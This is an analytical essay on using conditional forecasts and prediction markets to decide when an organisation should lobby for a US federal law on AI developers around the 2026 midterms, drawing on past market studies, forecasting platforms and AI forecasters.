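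Later in 2008, after an initiative by McCluskey, Intrade added real-money contracts on other outcomes conditional on who won the presidency. *Intrade's Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008) described them as possibly the first major case study of their kind. Because Obama won, the forecasts conditional on a John McCain victory could not be scored.

In *Statistically measuring 2016 presidential candidate electability* (February 2016), Hassett and Hartley estimated from market prices that Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio were the most electable Republicans and Hillary Clinton the most electable Democrat. They took Clinton's very high figure as a sign that Republicans might well nominate someone with little chance of winning. Republicans nominated Donald Trump, who beat her. One upset doesn't prove that the estimate for Clinton was wrong. A Republican strategist would have wanted to check the figures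 for Bush and Rubio, but that isn't possible because neither was nominated.

### Oil prices and the war in Iraq

In March 2003, before the war in Iraq began, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz published a conditional forecast of its effects in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* They took contracts on the betting exchange Tradesports that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date, and compared their price with oil and share prices over about five months. When the chance of his removal rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 1.5%.

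They used these movements to work out oil and share prices with and without a war. Oil stood at $35 and the contract implied a 75% chance of war. If certain war adds $10 to the price, the 75% chance had already added $7.50, so oil would cost $27.50 without a war and $37.50 with one. The same calculation put share prices about 15% lower with a war than without one.

The method avoids the common problem of reverse causation, because the price of oil was unlikely to have changed Washington's decision to invade. A strike in Venezuela was also moving oil prices at the time, and the researchers accounted for it separately.

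The United States invaded that month and removed Saddam in April. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) report in *Using Markets to Inform Policy* that the link between war news and prices held after the original study. The war's immediate consequences were better than traders had expected, and the industries and countries that had suffered most from war news recovered. Traders had been right about which prices depended on the war but, in that one case, too pessimistic about its consequences. This outcome was within the range implied by option prices, which gave a 70% chance that shares would fall by no more than 15% and a 10% chance that they would fall by more than 30%. Nobody can check the $27.50 figure, because the war took place.

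The nominee and war forecasts together covered at least 17 conditions: five in Iowa in 1996, two Democrats and two possible presidents in 2008, six candidates in 2016, and war or no war. Five of these conditions happened, and each had been considered the most likely in its group. These forecasts therefore don't show how accurate conditional prices are for unlikely conditions, where theory predicts the largest errors.

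### When the bill comes before the election

Some recent joint contracts are less relevant to the strategist's question than they look. Polymarket listed one on health-insurance subsidies and control of the House, but Congress would have acted on the subsidies before the election, so the contract's price couldn't show what a Democratic House would pass.

The price of a joint contract could show something about how a law would affect the election. In early March 2026, markets gave Democrats about an 80% chance of winning the House, according to Scott Alexander's column *Mantic Monday*. Suppose an extension of the subsidies had a 10% chance of passing before the election. If the extension made no difference to voters, a contract on both events would cost 8 cents. A price of 7 cents would put the chance of a Democratic House at 70% after an extension, perhaps because the extension would deprive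 Democrats of a campaign issue. Dividing 7 cents by 80% gives a P(bill | flip) of about 9%, but this does not measure the chance of a bill passing in the new Congress.

### The election-night test

An election night offers a way to test the other order, with the flip first and the bill second. Before the votes are in, a contract on the bill should cost an average of its two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result. Once the flip is certain, the price should jump to P(bill | flip). The size of the jump is

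$$\text{jump} = \big[1 - P(\text{flip})\big] \times \big[P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}) - P(\text{bill} \mid \text{no flip})\big]$$

The first check is whether the ordinary contract's price after the flip matches the conditional contract's earlier price. If the conditional contract cost 12 cents and the ordinary contract settles at 8 cents after the flip, at least one of the two prices was wrong. The second check estimates the flip's effect by dividing the jump in the ordinary contract's price by the surprise, 1 − P(flip). This estimate has much less confounding than one measured over a whole campaign, because people have already voted and changes in the economy or public opinion can't alter the result during the count. Some confounding remains, because the count can also reveal a mood among voters that the polls had missed.

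A jump of this kind happened on the Iowa exchange outside an election. On 7 November 1995, traders gave Colin Powell more than a 60% chance of having his name placed in nomination at the Republican convention. The next morning he announced a press conference, and within minutes the price of that bet was close to zero. Clinton's chance of winning the popular vote rose by an unusually large amount that day. Berg and Rietz estimated that, over 137 days around the announcement, each 10-point rise in Powell's chance went with a fall of about 0.4 points in Clinton's. By that estimate, losing Powell raised Clinton's chance by between 2 and 3 points.

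Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz applied the method to share prices in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (2011). They used half-hourly price changes on election night in 2004 to estimate that George W. Bush's re-election raised share prices by 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. This is slightly lower than Wolfers and Zitzewitz's first estimate from the same night.

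Snowberg and colleagues also showed how much the estimated effect depends on knowing the odds. Without a market, a researcher has to guess Bush's chance beforehand and choose when to start and stop measuring. They tried three plausible guesses and nine plausible time windows. The 27 estimates ran from −7.5% to +12.8%, and only one matched the market-based figure. For the presidential elections from 1928 to 1996, giving each side a 50% chance in each election produced an estimated effect of 1.3% for a Republican victory, too small to distinguish from zero. Using the betting odds of the day raised the estimate to 3.0%, which was statistically significant.

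For control of Congress, the estimates are much smaller.

| Election night | Result | Estimated effect on the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Senate passes to Republicans | +0.6% |
| 2004 | Bush beats Kerry | +2.1% |
| 2006 | Senate passes to Democrats | −0.2% |
| 2006 | House passes to Democrats | None detected |

The 2006 election, when Democrats won both chambers under a Republican president, most resembles 2026. Republicans' chance of keeping the Senate began the night at 70%, rose above 90% on early exit polls, and fell to 10% when the last counties in Virginia and Missouri reported. Share prices rose and fell slightly with these odds. They didn't react separately when Virginia's seat went to the Democrats, and Snowberg and colleagues infer that traders cared more about which party held the majority than about one extra vote.

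The House result is weaker evidence because Republicans started the night with less than a 20% chance of keeping the House, so share prices already reflected most of the effect of losing it. If losing the House changed share prices by 1% in total, the result would have moved them by less than 0.2% that night. A study that finds no effect in such a case can't rule out a real one.

The choice of when to measure share prices could also have distorted the result, because Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned the day after the vote. A researcher who measured the change from before the vote until after his resignation would have concluded that a Democratic House raised share prices by more than 2%. One who stopped measuring before he resigned would have concluded that it lowered them by more than 2%.

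### November 2026

Trading in contracts on AI laws was too thin on election night to show anything. The contracts also expire by the time the new majorities take over, so any price move could have reflected only what traders expected of the outgoing Congress.

Even a contract that ran to January 2029 would have been hard to interpret, because the election should have raised its price by only about 1.2 cents. The base-rate estimates give a law on AI developers a 10% chance under a Democratic Congress and a 5% chance under a Republican one. On the last day, the exchanges gave Democrats about a 76% chance of winning the Senate, and their chance of winning the House was so high that the Senate was the main uncertainty. The contract should therefore have cost about 8.8 cents before the vote and 10 cents after it. Polymarket's AI contract had moved by more than 1.2 cents on $17 of trading, so no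 one could have distinguished the election's effect from that of a small order placed for no particular reason.

The result would also have depended on whose odds the researcher used. If the contract had risen by exactly one cent, the researcher would have estimated that the flip raised the bill's chance by about 4 points using Polymarket's 76% for the Senate, or by 2 points using The Economist's 50%.

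Large share indexes can reveal effects of a fifth of a per cent because enormous sums trade in them at all hours, but no comparable market exists for bills. The best evidence from November on how the flip affected AI legislation will be the legislation itself, which will take up to two years to arrive.

### A contract on the election-eve price

Alexander has suggested building the idea into the contracts. The January 2026 column *Mantic Monday* uses the example of a market on economic growth under each party. In the example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans. Democrats would add 3 points more growth than Republicans with or without the oil, but ordinary conditional prices show a gap of only 1.4 points, because about 38% of Republican victories follow an oil strike, compared with 6% of Democratic ones.

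Alexander's remedy is a second set of contracts that pay according to the conditional prices on the day before the election. By then traders know whether anyone has struck oil, so the gap between the parties is 3 points in either case. People who forecast those prices months ahead would average the two cases and also expect a 3-point gap. For an AI bill, the remedy would remove a false gap caused by public alarm about AI, if the alarm was visible by the day before the election.

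Alexander had never seen anyone try this, and it would work badly for bills because it needs an accurate price for both branches on election eve. When a branch is as unlikely as a Republican House was in 2026, a one-cent error is enough to spoil its price. A trader with money in the second set of contracts could also spend a few dollars to move the prices of the first set that day.

### Forecasting platforms

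Forecasting platforms whose users don't lock up money can avoid some of these costs. Metaculus lets people forecast conditional pairs, which are the chance of an outcome if some event happens and its chance if the event doesn't. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the crowd gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true.

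So only one of the two forecasts in each pair gets scored, and the 12-point gap between them, which is what a decision-maker usually wants to know, is never scored. Testing gaps takes a large collection of pairs. Suppose one crowd always answers 56% to a type of question, another always answers 44%, and the event happens 56% of the time. The expected difference between their Brier scores is 0.0144, which reaches two standard errors only after about 270 scored forecasts. If the condition comes true in only one pair in ten, that requires about 2,700 pairs.

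Metaculus ran a tournament for conditional questions, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. It opened with two pairs of questions, and Metaculus promised a new pair each week, according to the announcement *Metaculus Launches Conditional Cup*. At that rate it would have produced about 60 pairs, enough to reward good forecasters but far too few to show whether the gaps between the crowd's paired forecasts were right.

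The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to choose better forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy) which nearer-term events would most change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would shift their own forecasts. By this measure, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

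This measures what forecasters expect to learn, not how accurate they are, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts about 2100 for decades. The method is easier to apply to bills, because each bill passes or dies within a two-year Congress. The base-rate estimate for a law on AI developers is already a small tree, because it depends on whether party leaders reserve a bill number for the subject.

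### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can score every conditional forecast, including those whose conditions are never met. Teschner and colleagues had this advantage in their urn experiment, in which some people distorted prices when they traded alone. Because the traders already knew what was in the urns, the experiment tested their honesty more than their ability to reason about conditions.

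*An Experimental Test of Combinatorial Information Markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) tested that ability. The researchers gave each participant part of the information about several linked yes-or-no events. In one version three people forecast three events, and in another six people forecast eight events, which can combine in 256 ways. The researchers compared ordinary markets on single events, markets that allowed bets on any combination, and people who worked alone. In both versions the most accurate method was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price on any combination. A trader who knows something about "flip and bill" can therefore trade on it without waiting for another person to take the other side.

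Having a program to trade with matters for contracts on bills, because there is often nobody to take the other side. However, somebody has to cover the program's losses to better-informed traders. Each participant in the test also had some useful information about the right answer, which few people trading on a bill have.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can forecast questions that are too small to attract traders. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). Their lead was about as small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year before that.

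A strategist can therefore get a forecast of roughly professional quality on a question that no exchange lists, such as whether a particular committee will approve an audit requirement by June if its new chair schedules a hearing. She can also ask for forecasts both with and without the hearing, without worrying that traders have neglected the unlikely case.

A forecaster who asks a model separate questions about related events should check that the answers are consistent. For example, suppose the model gives an 80% chance of a flip, a 10% chance that the bill passes if there is a flip, and a 5% chance of both. The last figure should be 8%, which is 80% of 10%. A trader who could bet with the model at all three probabilities would make a certain profit of 3 cents per contract.

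In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models sets of logically related questions and measured how much a trader could win by betting on the contradictions in their answers. One of their checks is the rule used here, that the chance of both events must equal the chance of the first times the conditional chance of the second. Forecasters whose answers contradicted each other less also tended to have better Brier scores once the events were decided. The models tested are now two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but anyone can repeat the check in minutes.

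Passing a consistency check is only a minimum requirement. A model that gives an 80% chance of a flip, a 50% chance of the bill passing after a flip and a 40% chance of both is consistent but almost certainly wrong about the bill. A model can also mistake a difference between conditional probabilities for a causal effect, because it learned from text in which people make that mistake.

The larger benefit of using a model may be in testing. No crowd will forecast 2,700 conditional pairs about Congress, but a model can do it in an afternoon. Staff could write the pairs about ordinary events such as hearings, committee votes and amendments, whose outcomes are known within weeks. The events would have to happen after the model's training ends, or it might remember the results. Within a year, these forecasts would show how accurate the model is when a condition it called unlikely comes true, on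 which the nominee and war forecasts provide no evidence.

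## Using conditional forecasts to time work on AI bills

A strategist has to spend her budget long before anyone has checked the accuracy of thousands of conditional forecasts about Congress. She can still use rough forecasts if her choice would stay the same across a wide range of errors. Suppose an organisation can afford one large push for a federal law on AI developers, with advertising, expert testimony and months of its best lobbyists' time. In early December 2026, it can spend the money on the current Congress, which ends on 3 January, or save it for the Congress of 2027 and 2028.

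There is some case for spending effort on AI bills now. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Saxena reported that one of the bills that had cleared committee by then would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. The old Congress can also still act. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill restricting prediction markets, the first on that industry to clear either chamber (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*).

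### The gain from a push

Suppose a law has a 3% chance of passing in the old Congress without the push and 4% with it, and a 12% chance in the next Congress without the push and 18% with it. All four figures are illustrative, but the 12% is in line with estimates based on the record of past Congresses. Those estimates are about 10% assuming Democratic leaders had a one-in-four chance of making developer duties a priority, and 13% assuming a one-in-three chance.

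The organisation wants one law, from either Congress, so the tree has two branches for each choice.

| | Push now | Save the push |
|---|---|---|
| The old Congress passes a law | 4% | 3% |
| It doesn't, but the next one does | 96% × 12% = 11.5% | 97% × 18% = 17.5% |
| A law by January 2029 | 15.5% | 20.5% |

Saving the push for the next Congress is better by 5 points, because it would add 6 points to the chance of a law there and only 1 point in the current one. The overall chances, 3% in this Congress and 12% in the next, hardly affect this choice. If the next Congress had a 40% chance of passing a law and the push could raise that only to 40.5%, the organisation should spend the money now, even though the current Congress has only a 3% chance.

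A market price gives only a bill's chance of passing, not how much a push by the organisation would change it, and even that chance is hard to use here. Traders on a bill in the next Congress don't know whether the organisation will make its push. If they think it's as likely as not, and the bill has a 12% chance without the push and an 18% chance with it, a fair price is 15 cents. If the organisation took 15% as the chance without a push and compared it with its own estimate of 18% with one, it would conclude that the push adds 3 percentage points instead of 6.

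A bill's current chance of passage does give a hint about how much a push would add. Suppose a push multiplies the odds of passage by the same factor whatever the bill's starting chance. Going from 12% to 18% multiplies the odds by 1.6, and the same factor takes 3% to 4.7%, 50% to 62%, and 90% to 94%. So a push tends to add most when a bill's chance is near the middle. This is only a default, because a bill at 12% may need two more senators, whom a good campaign could win over, or it may need the president to drop an objection that no campaign will change.

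### How wrong the figures can be

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Figure used | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a push in the old Congress | 1 point | above 6.6 points |
| Gain from a push in the next Congress | 6 points | below 0.9 points |
| Chance in the old Congress without a push | 3% | above 85% |
| Chance in the next Congress without a push | 12% | never |
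| Value of a later law compared with an early one | 100% | below 17% |

A prediction market could estimate a bill's chance of passing without a push. That estimate can be wrong by 80 percentage points without changing the choice of when to push, as long as the gains from pushing stay the same. A strategist with a week for research should therefore spend it estimating those gains.

The election could have mattered more in September, when nobody knew who would control the next Congress. Suppose that in a Republican Congress the push would have raised a law's chance from 4% to 6%. That 2-point gain is still larger than the 1 point available in the old Congress, so the organisation should have saved its money regardless of the election forecasts. If the push would have added nothing under Republicans, saving the money made sense as long as a Democratic Congress had at least a 16% chance. In December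 2025, Kalshi's traders gave Republicans a 68% chance of keeping the Senate, which already implied a 32% chance of a Democratic Senate, twice that threshold.

An early push might also help in the next Congress, because staff who learned the subject often stay after the bill expires. It would change the choice only if it added at least 5.1 points to the chance of passage in that Congress, which is most of what a push made then would add.

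### The cost of delay

Some Democrats argue that delay is dangerous. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver rules. In a letter to his party's leaders on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said that each day without action brings the dangers closer (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

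In the tree, pushing now is the better choice only if a later law is worth less than 17% of an early one. If the later law comes about 18 months after the early one, a law would have to lose half its value every seven months. Someone who expects catastrophic AI systems within a year or two might believe that. But she should also count the delay between enactment and effect, which is 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues called this delay the bill's biggest problem, though they noted that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

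Delay matters more when the organisation compares 2027–28 with the Congress after that. The same arithmetic that favours waiting once can favour waiting again. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing in 2029–30 if none has passed before, and a push then would raise it to 40%. That is a gain of 10 points, compared with 6 from a push in 2027–28. Saving the money a second time is the better choice unless a law in 2029–30 is worth less than about 57% of one in 2027–28, which would mean that delay halves a law's value in under two and a half years. Many people who work on AI safety would say a law loses value faster than that, and if they are right, they should push in 2027–28.

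### A chain in place of one question

A single forecast of whether a bill will pass doesn't show where the bill is likely to fail. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability that the bill clears each step, assuming it has cleared all the earlier ones, and multiply these to get its overall chance of passing. The figures here are again illustrative, and they produce the 12% in the tree.

| Step, given that the earlier ones succeed | Republican Congress | Democratic Congress |
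|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves a bill with binding duties | 50% | 80% |
| The House passes it | 50% | 75% |
| The Senate finds 60 votes | 40% | 50% |
| The duties survive in the final text | 80% | 80% |
| The president signs, or Congress overrides his veto | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 4% | 12% |

In this example the flip triples the chance of a law, from 4% to 12%. Most of the increase comes from the first two rows, where the chance of House passage rises from 25% to 60%, and the rest comes from the Senate row. The last two rows don't change, so a bill that gets 60 votes in the Senate has a 40% chance of becoming law in either Congress.

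Conditional forecasts help people interpret the news in 2027. If the House passes a bill, it will make headlines, but a forecaster who already gave House passage a 60% chance should raise her estimate that the bill becomes law only from 12% to 20%.

The chain of forecasts also shows where lobbying could help most. If the organisation could guarantee committee approval, the chance of the bill becoming law would rise from 12% to 15%. Raising the chance of a signature from 50% to 75% would take it to 18%. The larger gain is therefore in lobbying the Republicans whose opinion Trump cares about, though lobbyists may prefer to work on the committee because Democrats will chair it from January and the meetings should go well.

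Two mistakes make a chain's estimate too low. The first is using an unconditional probability where the step needs a conditional one. A forecaster may think that Trump would sign one AI bill in five, but a bill that reaches him will already have Republican votes in the Senate and probably some concessions to his own staff. Using 20% in the last row lowers the answer from 12% to about 5%. The second is splitting a step into many small ones. Four Senate steps at 80% each multiply to 41%, so a forecaster who divides the 60-vote row this way lowers her estimate without any new information.

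The chain of conditional forecasts covers only a standalone bill. If a duty has a 5% chance of becoming law as part of a defence or spending bill, that route adds at most 5 percentage points to the duty's overall chance of becoming law.

### What people have predicted since the election

Predictions about AI law since 3 November differ mostly over the last row of the chain. Hashim (2026), who edits the newsletter Transformer, makes the most optimistic one in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He suspects that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. If Democrats have 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hashim expects those votes to be easier to find because election losses will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and because industry-funded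 campaign groups did badly while safety groups won. He thinks Trump might sign the bill, since AI companies are softening their opposition and Trump may blame the advisers who led the party to defeat.

The count of senators is the best-supported part of this prediction. Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, as Hickenlooper also wrote, although the total was still unsettled at the time. The rest interprets people's moods the morning after an election. The timetable is bolder than the prediction itself, because Congress passes most of its laws in its second year. In May 2007, the first of the Democrats' six campaign promises became law as part of a war funding bill.

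A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), was much more cautious. It gave any legislation "steep odds" while Trump is in office, since he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also pointed to the veto. Even in the best case, with 56 senators and the 261 House members that Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, which looks out of reach.

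The same Reuters report quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. He said a crisis or a must-pass bill could offer a way past the president's opposition. Democrats told Reuters that committee control would let them question executives under oath and build support for action if AI caused real harm. On this view, hearings in 2027 would prepare a bill that could get through the later steps after an incident.

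According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned about the precedent of social media, which Congress debated for years after 2016 without passing meaningful rules, leaving the platforms to judges and juries. Privacy legislation failed in a similar way. Newton also thinks the stakes are higher and the technology is moving faster this time, which would make the precedent a worse guide.

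Others expect something more modest than a licensing system. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reporting. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard is possible.

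Democrats hadn't settled on a plan. In November, senators were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Hickenlooper wanted the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day that included outside evaluations of models, and he suggested a select committee on AI. Chuck Schumer, whom Reuters expected to become majority leader, named consumers' energy costs from data centres as a priority. Most voters see that as an AI issue, but a law about electricity bills would put no duty on the companies that train the models.

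Investors seem to have expected some restriction, since technology shares fell sharply two days after the vote. Reuters attributed the fall both to fears that Congress would slow AI development and to doubts about whether the industry's spending would pay off. State and local limits on data centres had also passed that week, so the fall doesn't show that investors expected a federal law.

### Four questions worth asking

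A good question names a date and a rule that fits what the strategist cares about. These four share one rule. A law counts if it is a federal statute that requires developers of AI models, defined by general capability or training computation, to do at least one of these things, with a penalty for failing:

- let a government body or an independent organisation test or audit their models
- report safety incidents to a federal agency
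- get approval before releasing a model

The bill's number and title don't matter, and the law still counts if it is part of a defence or spending package.

The first two duties resemble ones in the original FRONTIER Act, which also required model cards (documents that describe a model) and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance. A bill that required only publication would not count under the rule, so a group that would be content with published safety plans should add that duty. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would count. The revised FRONTIER Act would count if its outside evaluations are compulsory, but a rule that required a "binding safety standard" would exclude it because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

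1. Will the Congress that meets from January 2027 pass a law that counts, and will it take effect as law by 20 January 2029?
2. If an AI system causes at least $1 billion of damage in 2027, according to a finding that a federal agency publishes by 30 June 2028, will a law that counts be on the books by 20 January 2029? And if there is no such finding?
3. If the White House issues a formal statement supporting a bill that meets the rule by 30 September 2027, will a law that counts be on the books by 20 January 2029? And if it doesn't?
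4. If Democrats hold the presidency and both chambers on 20 January 2029, and no law that counts exists by then, will one be enacted by 3 January 2031? And if they don't hold all three?

The first three questions use a deadline of 20 January rather than 3 January because a president can sign a bill days after the Congress that passed it has expired. The second question limits the incident to 2027 so that Congress has at least a year to respond. Without that limit, an incident in December 2028 would count as a case in which Congress did nothing.

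The second question measures damage in dollars because a contract on an AI incident defined by deaths could be illegal if the bill the Senate passed in November becomes law. The bill would ban exchanges from offering contracts tied to terrorism, war or an individual's death, as Grigera Naón reported. Forecasting platforms that don't take money would probably be unaffected.

The third question isolates the president's step, and its answer is useful for planning. But it doesn't show what the organisation would achieve by winning over the White House, because the White House tends to support bills that are already doing well. The fourth question gives the 2029–30 figure needed for the comparison with a later push.

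None of these gives an estimate of how much the organisation's own push would help. To get one, the organisation can ask the same forecasters the first question twice on the same day, once assuming the push goes ahead and once assuming it doesn't, and tell them exactly what the push involves.

### When a published forecast changes the result

On 10 October, Polymarket posted on social media that the Clarity Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, had a 5% chance of becoming law. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) told investors that traders considered the bill "all but dead". Donors who read that may stop giving, and a senator's staff may stop returning calls.

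A published forecast can lower a bill's chance of passing and still score as accurate. Suppose several allied groups will join the push only if the published chance is above 15%, and the bill has an 18% chance with their help and 12% without it. If a forecaster publishes 12%, the groups stay away and 12% is correct. If she publishes 18%, they join and 18% is correct. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated over a hundred such bills, but six fewer bills would pass with the 12% forecast. High forecasts can also do harm, by making allies complacent or prompting opponents to spend money against the bill.

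In *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, Levy (2026) describes a similar worry about elections, that candidates could use favourable odds to raise money or win endorsements. Levy also reports a study by the economist Colin Camerer in which one large bet on a horse led other people to back it, though the effect faded closer to the race. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, replied that a manipulated price quickly corrects in a highly liquid market with strong traders. Markets on AI bills have little liquidity and few strong traders, so his reply doesn't cover them. An organisation can avoid most of the risk of manipulation by keeping its own forecasts private, but it would lose outside criticism that might have improved them.

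People who decide the outcome may also trade on it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, give congressional staff and members as an example. In their model, Alice and Bob each hold some private information. Alice trades first, Bob may or may not trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays according to the average of their votes. If Alice has pushed the price above 50%, she makes more money by voting yes, whatever she believes. If Bob trades, his vote also depends on the price she set, not on what he knows.

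The price is informative only if Bob is unlikely to trade. When he is likely enough to trade, Alice sets the price at a fixed point, 75% or 25% under one common payment rule, which leaves enough profit for him to vote her way. The price then carries almost no information about the merits. In one calculated example, this happens once the chance that Bob trades exceeds about 5%.

Some differences between Congress and the model make the result less alarming. A senator casts one vote in a hundred, and no contract on an AI bill has offered enough profit to be worth an unpopular vote. Senators also care about re-election, whereas the model's voters care only about their winnings. But people do trade on contests they can influence. Levy reports that Kalshi disclosed on 31 August that it had fined and suspended Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, for trading on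 her own race. A staff member who can delay a hearing could trade on that influence more easily than a senator could, because few people would notice.

### Passage of a weakened bill

A campaign that measures its success by passage has a reason to accept amendments that make passage easier. Without the row on binding duties, the chain for a Democratic Congress gives a 15% chance that some version becomes law, 12% with the duties and 3% without them. Suppose the coalition drops its objections to weakening amendments, and the chance of passage rises to 20%, but the duties survive in only half of the cases where the bill passes. The price in a market on the bill would rise by 5 cents, while the chance of the law the coalition wanted would fall from 12% to 10%.

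The loss is larger if a weak law does harm. Some weak laws would override state laws, and any weak law lets Congress turn to other issues. If a strong law counts as 1 and a weak one as −0.5, the first situation is worth 10.5 points and the second 5.

This was disputed in 2026. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could remove the chance to pass stronger rules. Whether a weak law would do that depends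 on how Congress behaves after a first law. If Congress usually returns to a subject and tightens the rules, a weak law is a step forward, and the −0.5 should be a positive number. An organisation should settle this question before it asks for any forecast, because the answer determines which bills it counts as a success.

### Forecasts and expert judgment

Even a lobbyist with twenty years on Capitol Hill, who may see little use in forecasts, has reason to put her judgment into numbers. Without them, a prediction can be too vague to check. Mills's remark that legislation is likelier than people think can't be proved wrong, because he didn't say how likely or what people think. Hashim did give a rough date, so by the summer of 2027 readers will know whether he was right about passage. Many experts also have reasons to shade their views. Advocates raise money on the idea that a victory is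 close, and lobbyists for industry earn more when their clients are alarmed. A forecaster whose accuracy is scored has some reason to resist these incentives.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two colleagues who put a law's chances at 5% and 20% may argue for an hour about Congress in general. If they each fill in the chain of conditional probabilities, they may find that they disagree only about whether the president would sign, and they can discuss that instead.

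One argument for relying on a lobbyist instead is that forecasters have no track record on bills to compare with the lobbyist's. No one has published a separate accuracy score for prediction markets on legislation, and a few hundred dollars can move the price of a contract on an AI bill. A lobbyist may also know that a committee chair has privately promised a vote, which a crowd has no way of knowing. Her knowledge matters most for estimating how much a grant would raise a bill's chance of passing, which no market forecasts. A funder can learn little about this from a forecast that the law is unlikely to pass.

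A lobbyist's private knowledge usually concerns one or two steps in a bill's passage, and she may be no better than an outsider at estimating the other probabilities or multiplying them together. An organisation can ask her for a probability on each step she knows, get the rest from outside forecasters, and record every forecast with its date. Committee votes will come within months, so the organisation can soon check her forecasts against the results. If she gave ten committee votes a 50% chance each and nine succeeded, she was too cautious, and her count of supportive Republican senators may need rechecking.
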